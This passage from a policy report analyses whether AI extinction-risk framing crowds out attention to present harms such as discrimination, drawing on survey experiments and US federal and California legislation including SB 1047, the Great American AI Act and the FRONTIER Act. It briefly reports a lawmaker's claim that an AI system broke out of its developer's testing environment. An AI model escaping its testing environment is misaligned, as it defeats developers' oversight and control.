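For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually while playing risks down. Politicians continued to act against present harms. For example, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

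Their reply is weaker against the simple point that time is limited. Newsom's signatures show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how many more such bills California would have passed if SB 1047 had not taken up so much of the session. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that Google searches on AI ethics held steady or grew and that ethics organisations kept their funding, but searches and funding might have grown faster without the competition.

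### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, can draw firmer conclusions about cause and effect because they randomly assigned what participants read. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

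The table gives the average change, compared with the control group, among people who had read about existential threats.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant |
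| How serious immediate harm would be (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| How likely immediate harm is (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one figure in the other three rows shows a fall, whereas all three rows would show falls if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the seriousness of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

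The third study was designed partly to test whether such results would hold up, and this result did not. The true effect in that study, calculated from the figures Hoes and Gilardi report, probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4 points. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

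Reading five headlines in a survey is weak exposure compared with years of news coverage. A more important limit is that participants can rate both kinds of harm as very serious without having to choose between them. The experiments are good evidence that people can hold both worries at once, but critics who fear distraction mostly have in mind institutions that must choose, such as a committee that can't give both topics the same hearing slot.

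### Legislators' time, money and staff

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". That could happen even if no member of the public became less worried about those harms.

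Direct evidence on these resources is scarce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding and lobbying out of their study, although they think these may be the main causes of hostility between the fields. Hung and colleagues found federal laws that took up to 664 days to pass, but their examples concern flood forecasting, staff training and human trafficking, so the delays don't show whether one framing slows the other down. The staffing estimate for Colorado's act on automated decisions would be useful if there were similar estimates for the offices that supervise frontier developers.

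A proper test would compare the hearing days, enforcement staff and research grants devoted to each subject before and after an event such as the extinction statement of May 2023. The results would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier and drawn attention to AI risks of every kind. For now, the best substitute is to look at particular sessions in which legislators may have traded one agenda for the other.

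## Bargains and coalitions: where the framings competed and where they joined

In the summer of 2026 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session for amending AI legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted to focus on child safety instead. Critics of the catastrophic framing usually fear the reverse, that talk of catastrophe will distract from present harm. Cruz may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of votes, but either concern can evidently displace the other on a committee's agenda.

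People who hold different framings can also compete for space in a single bill. They can conflict over whether American states keep the power to act, if Congress offers federal rules on one danger in return for overriding state laws on another. But they sometimes use the same legal tools, vote together or work in the same institutions.

### SB 1047 and the complaint about present harm

California's SB 1047, the bill on mass-casualty risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew the usual complaint that it neglected present harms. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, wrote to its sponsor that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Both had other objections, including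 the bill's likely effect on open-source developers, so it is unclear whether adding provisions on discrimination would have gained their support.

The bill's supporters were more mixed than this complaint suggests. Its official sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

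That session's main bill on discrimination by automated tools, AB 2930, never reached a final vote. Business groups had fought it, and senators had already narrowed it to employment decisions. Those two facts explain its failure well enough that competition with SB 1047 need not have played a part.

Li later helped lead the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53. At least one prominent critic of the 2024 bill was therefore willing to work on catastrophic risk when the proposed instrument was disclosure.

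### The vote of 99 to 1

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have applied to laws on both hiring software and frontier models, so both camps had a reason to oppose it.

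Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors signed another. More than a hundred organisations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Alphabet Workers Union, wrote to congressional leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory of the 2023 statement on extinction, argued in the New York Times that AI was changing far too fast for a ten-year freeze.

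The opponents agreed on less than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses. Blackburn then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to drop the moratorium. Many governors and attorneys general simply wanted to keep their own powers.

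Groups opposed to a moratorium on state laws can easily stay allied because each can defend the laws it likes without endorsing the others, but this becomes harder when Congress offers some of them something they want.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June 2026, two members of Congress, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, made such an offer when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have turned much of California's SB 53 into federal law for developers of the largest models and required them to undergo outside audits.

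The proposal would have kept California's revenue threshold for large developers, its requirement that they publish safety frameworks, and its deadlines for incident reports, but the reports would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, and whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could have recovered double back pay. State attorneys general could have received the reports and helped enforce the rules.

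The draft also fixed some weaknesses in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have had to report theft of model weights or loss of control even if it hurt no one. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk left out the words "single incident", so a court could more easily have added together the losses from 300 frauds of $5 million each.

*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would have required developers to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and to undergo a new audit every six months after that. The audit section would have expired three years after enactment, so developers who waited until the deadline would have had four rounds of audits (at 12, 18, 24 and 30 months). The draft would also have protected auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct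 by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than civil cases usually require.

In return, states would have been unable for three years to pass or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before making a model available, including choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

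The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It lists California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content as pre-empted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalised and pre-empted laws. Neither kind would have been enforceable, but similar federal duties would have replaced the federalised laws.

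The White House had already made the same distinction between development and use. In March it argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should keep general laws that protect children and consumers, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports.

This line nearly separates the two framings, since laws on catastrophic risk mostly regulate developers before release, while laws on discrimination mostly regulate employers, banks and landlords that use AI. The June draft would therefore mainly have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with federal ones. Rights groups had most reason to fear a different trade, in which federal safety rules came in return for ending state civil-rights laws.

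### Were laws on discrimination and children exempt?

The June draft's section on pre-emption mentions neither discrimination nor children, but it would have spared three kinds of state law that protect children and guard against discrimination: laws of general application, common-law claims, and rules on what happens once a model is available. Trahan's staff listed civil-rights laws, workplace protections, consumer privacy and laws on child sexual abuse material as examples of what would survive.

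The protection was therefore partial. A state probably could not have enforced a rule requiring developers to test models for racial bias before selling them to employers, because that would regulate development, but it could still have required employers to audit the finished tool. Similarly, a state could have required companion chatbots to remind children to take breaks, but might not have been able to control how companies trained them to talk to children.

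The table compares the June draft with the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| General law against job discrimination | Survives | Survives |
| Employers must tell applicants about an AI tool | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbots must remind minors to take breaks | Survives | Survives |
| Developers must publish summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Frozen | Apparently survives |
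| Developers must test hiring models for bias before release (invented example) | Probably frozen | Apparently survives |
| Developers must publish plans for catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Frozen | Overridden |
| The state may limit recursive self-improvement (California proposal) | Frozen | Unclear |

In the June draft, the framings compete most clearly over AB 2013. Artists and privacy advocates can use the summaries AB 2013 requires to learn what went into a model, and the draft would have taken those summaries away for three years. Trahan's staff defended this by saying that AB 2013 applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The new federal duties would have been a poor replacement because they were about catastrophes.

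Many state laws also mix development with use, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes. Colorado's repealed 2024 act placed a duty of care on both developers and employers. If it had still been in force, a court would have had to decide whether the developers' duty regulated how companies build a tool or how they sell it. Companies would have had a strong incentive to argue that it regulated how they build it.

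### Who objected to the June draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also criticised it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups opposed it too.

Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft would give up present and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". She overstates the effect on existing laws, most of which would have survived. Her claim is fairer about what campaigners like her stood to gain, because although the draft would have raised penalties for fraud committed with AI, almost all its new duties on developers concerned catastrophic risk.

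Safety groups objected too, although the draft addressed the harms that worry them most. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum for state law instead of a minimum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

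Steinhauser's argument matters because a safety group was rejecting a safety bill partly to protect laws based on the other framing. Whether he meant it sincerely or saw that allies would help defend state safety laws, it is evidence of a working coalition.

The Institute for Law & AI was willing to give up some state powers for the right federal law. It opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

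Unions had more to gain from the draft than other groups with present-day concerns. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, and to include an estimate of the share of lost jobs due to AI. The draft also contained sections on AI education, employment forecasts and help for displaced workers, but these did not win the unions' support.

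An earlier draft, from March 2026, was even broader. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft combined rights over people's voices and likenesses with copyright rules and quarterly reports on AI layoffs. Putting so much in one bill can attract support from each group, but it also gives them all provisions to oppose.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. The bill kept the draft's rules for frontier developers but dropped its workforce title, including the layoff notices. In this case, catastrophic risk did displace the other concerns. But congressional procedure explains this at least as well as any preference for one framing, because a bill that covers fewer subjects has to get through fewer committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only two committees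 for this bill.

The bill would impose three levels of duty on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the Act explains:

- Every such developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
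- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

A test that counts spending as well as revenue covers more of the rich start-ups that state laws regulate lightly. A start-up that spends billions and sells almost nothing would still have only the lightest duties.

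The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day. SB 1047, which Newsom had found too strict, gave officials no such direct power, so this proposal by two members of opposing parties went further.

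The bill came out the week the public learned of the Hugging Face breach, and the breach changed the debate. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

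The pre-emption clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It expressly preserves general laws, laws that protect minors, and rules on the use of AI. The sponsors' summary still doesn't mention discrimination, but a state law on bias in hiring models would now fall outside the clause, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover such bias.

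The clause could be awkward for California's officials because their November proposals on independent testing and faster incident reports cover subjects that the bill would reserve for the federal government. A state cap on recursive self-improvement isn't clearly within any of the three areas, so a court might have to decide whether it would remain valid.

Several safety groups then changed their position or became more favorable to the proposal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it was meaningfully better than the draft. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supported it but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

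These quotations come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, and the sponsor chose favourable ones. None is from a union or civil-rights organisation. The coalition against pre-emption may therefore be divisible, with safety groups prepared to accept a federal law that offers the other groups nothing. But narrower pre-emption, the change that satisfied many of the safety groups, also protected state laws on bias and training data, so the other groups gained from the bargaining even if they weren't part of it.

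### The Senate's duty of care

The bill Senate negotiators were drafting in September would go further than the House bill on developers' duties. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks, writes that developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

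It is surprising that a duty of care has come up in a Senate negotiation led partly by Republicans, because companies had defeated similar duties in California and Colorado. Cruz is working on the bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz has said the bill is about biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the main dispute is over who should run those tests.

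The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could check whether it exempted protections against discrimination or for children. The difference between the two House texts shows that such exemptions matter more than the word "override".

### California's expert panel

The panel that advised on California's November 2026 proposals brought the framings together in one institution. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists four members:

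- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, who led the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.
- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment.
- Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University.
- Jason Goldman, a board member of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.

The resulting report recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, one of the most speculative concerns of the catastrophic framing. A state agency consulted the panel, so Nelson doesn't necessarily support every recommendation, but she publicly criticised "a cavalier attitude toward risk" among large technology companies. Her criticism of how companies behave fits the sociotechnical framing, yet it also leads her to support outside control of frontier developers.

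Reich made a similar point when he said that a frontier developer's cafeteria sandwiches receive more oversight than its models. People can agree with him without deciding whether extinction or discrimination is the greater danger. This may be why people from both camps support independent oversight but disagree over lists of compulsory risks, as they did over Europe's code of practice.

The cooperation was uneven, however. The main recommendations concern dangerous models, and none would give a rejected job applicant a new right. A civil-rights expert's advice on catastrophe doesn't show that civil-rights groups got anything in return. Most of the outside supporters whom Newsroom America quotes, including AVERI, the Secure AI Project and Bullock, work on AI safety or auditing, but the article relies on the governor's own releases and isn't a full survey of opinion.

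Auditors could eventually serve both framings. California's SB 813 lets verification organisations examine any risk from an AI system, including bias. The two House texts use the same kind of organisation but limit its assessments to catastrophic risk. A later Congress could add discrimination to those assessments without creating a new institution, although the auditors would need different skills.

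### Lobbying and party control

A simpler explanation of all these outcomes is that companies and parties decided them, and that the framings supplied arguments for positions people already held. The money involved makes this plausible. *Forbes* put the lobbying fight over state AI laws at $150 million, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Party control also explains why no federal duty on developers has passed, since the Trump White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

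Industry and the White House both wanted to stop state AI laws, but they repeatedly failed even though Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. The Senate removed the moratorium on those laws in July 2025. Republicans then dropped another block on state laws from the annual defence bill, and Thune called the proposal "controversial". Opposition from Republican governors and attorneys general who wanted to protect their states' powers explains these defeats better than industry money does.

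The lobbying explanation is also connected to the framings, because Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading group on the states' side, receives money from donors concerned with AI safety. Some of the lobbying against pre-emption is therefore a result of the catastrophic framing, and it has also helped to keep laws on discrimination and chatbots in force. This is probably the largest practical benefit that either framing has gained from the other in the United States.

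Party politics may also determine which framing a bipartisan bill can use. The final version of Trump's December 2025 order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but not SB 53. A Republican could more easily defend a bill about bioweapons and escaped models than one about disparate impact. If Republican opposition is why neither House text contains duties on discrimination, legislators would probably have left them out even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

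### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January, when Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee's agenda. Unless the current Congress passes them first, the FRONTIER Act and any Senate bill will expire, and their supporters will have to start again with new committee chairs.

There was little sign in the 2026 midterm campaign that fear of catastrophe had crowded out other concerns about AI. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The news site Transformer found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that pro-safety campaign groups did well and industry groups did poorly. It judged strong legislation much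 more likely than before, although Trump would have to sign it or Congress override his veto.

Democrats will have to decide how much to put in one bill. They could add protections against discrimination to the federal rules for frontier developers, which would please civil-rights groups but give Trump a reason to reject it. Or they could pass a narrow bill on catastrophic risk and leave discrimination to the states, as the FRONTIER Act would. Reason magazine reported in November that Representative Greg Casar had named a ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress.

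California may act first under Becerra, who takes office as governor in January and says AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Newsom asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". No federal statute yet prevents California from acting first.
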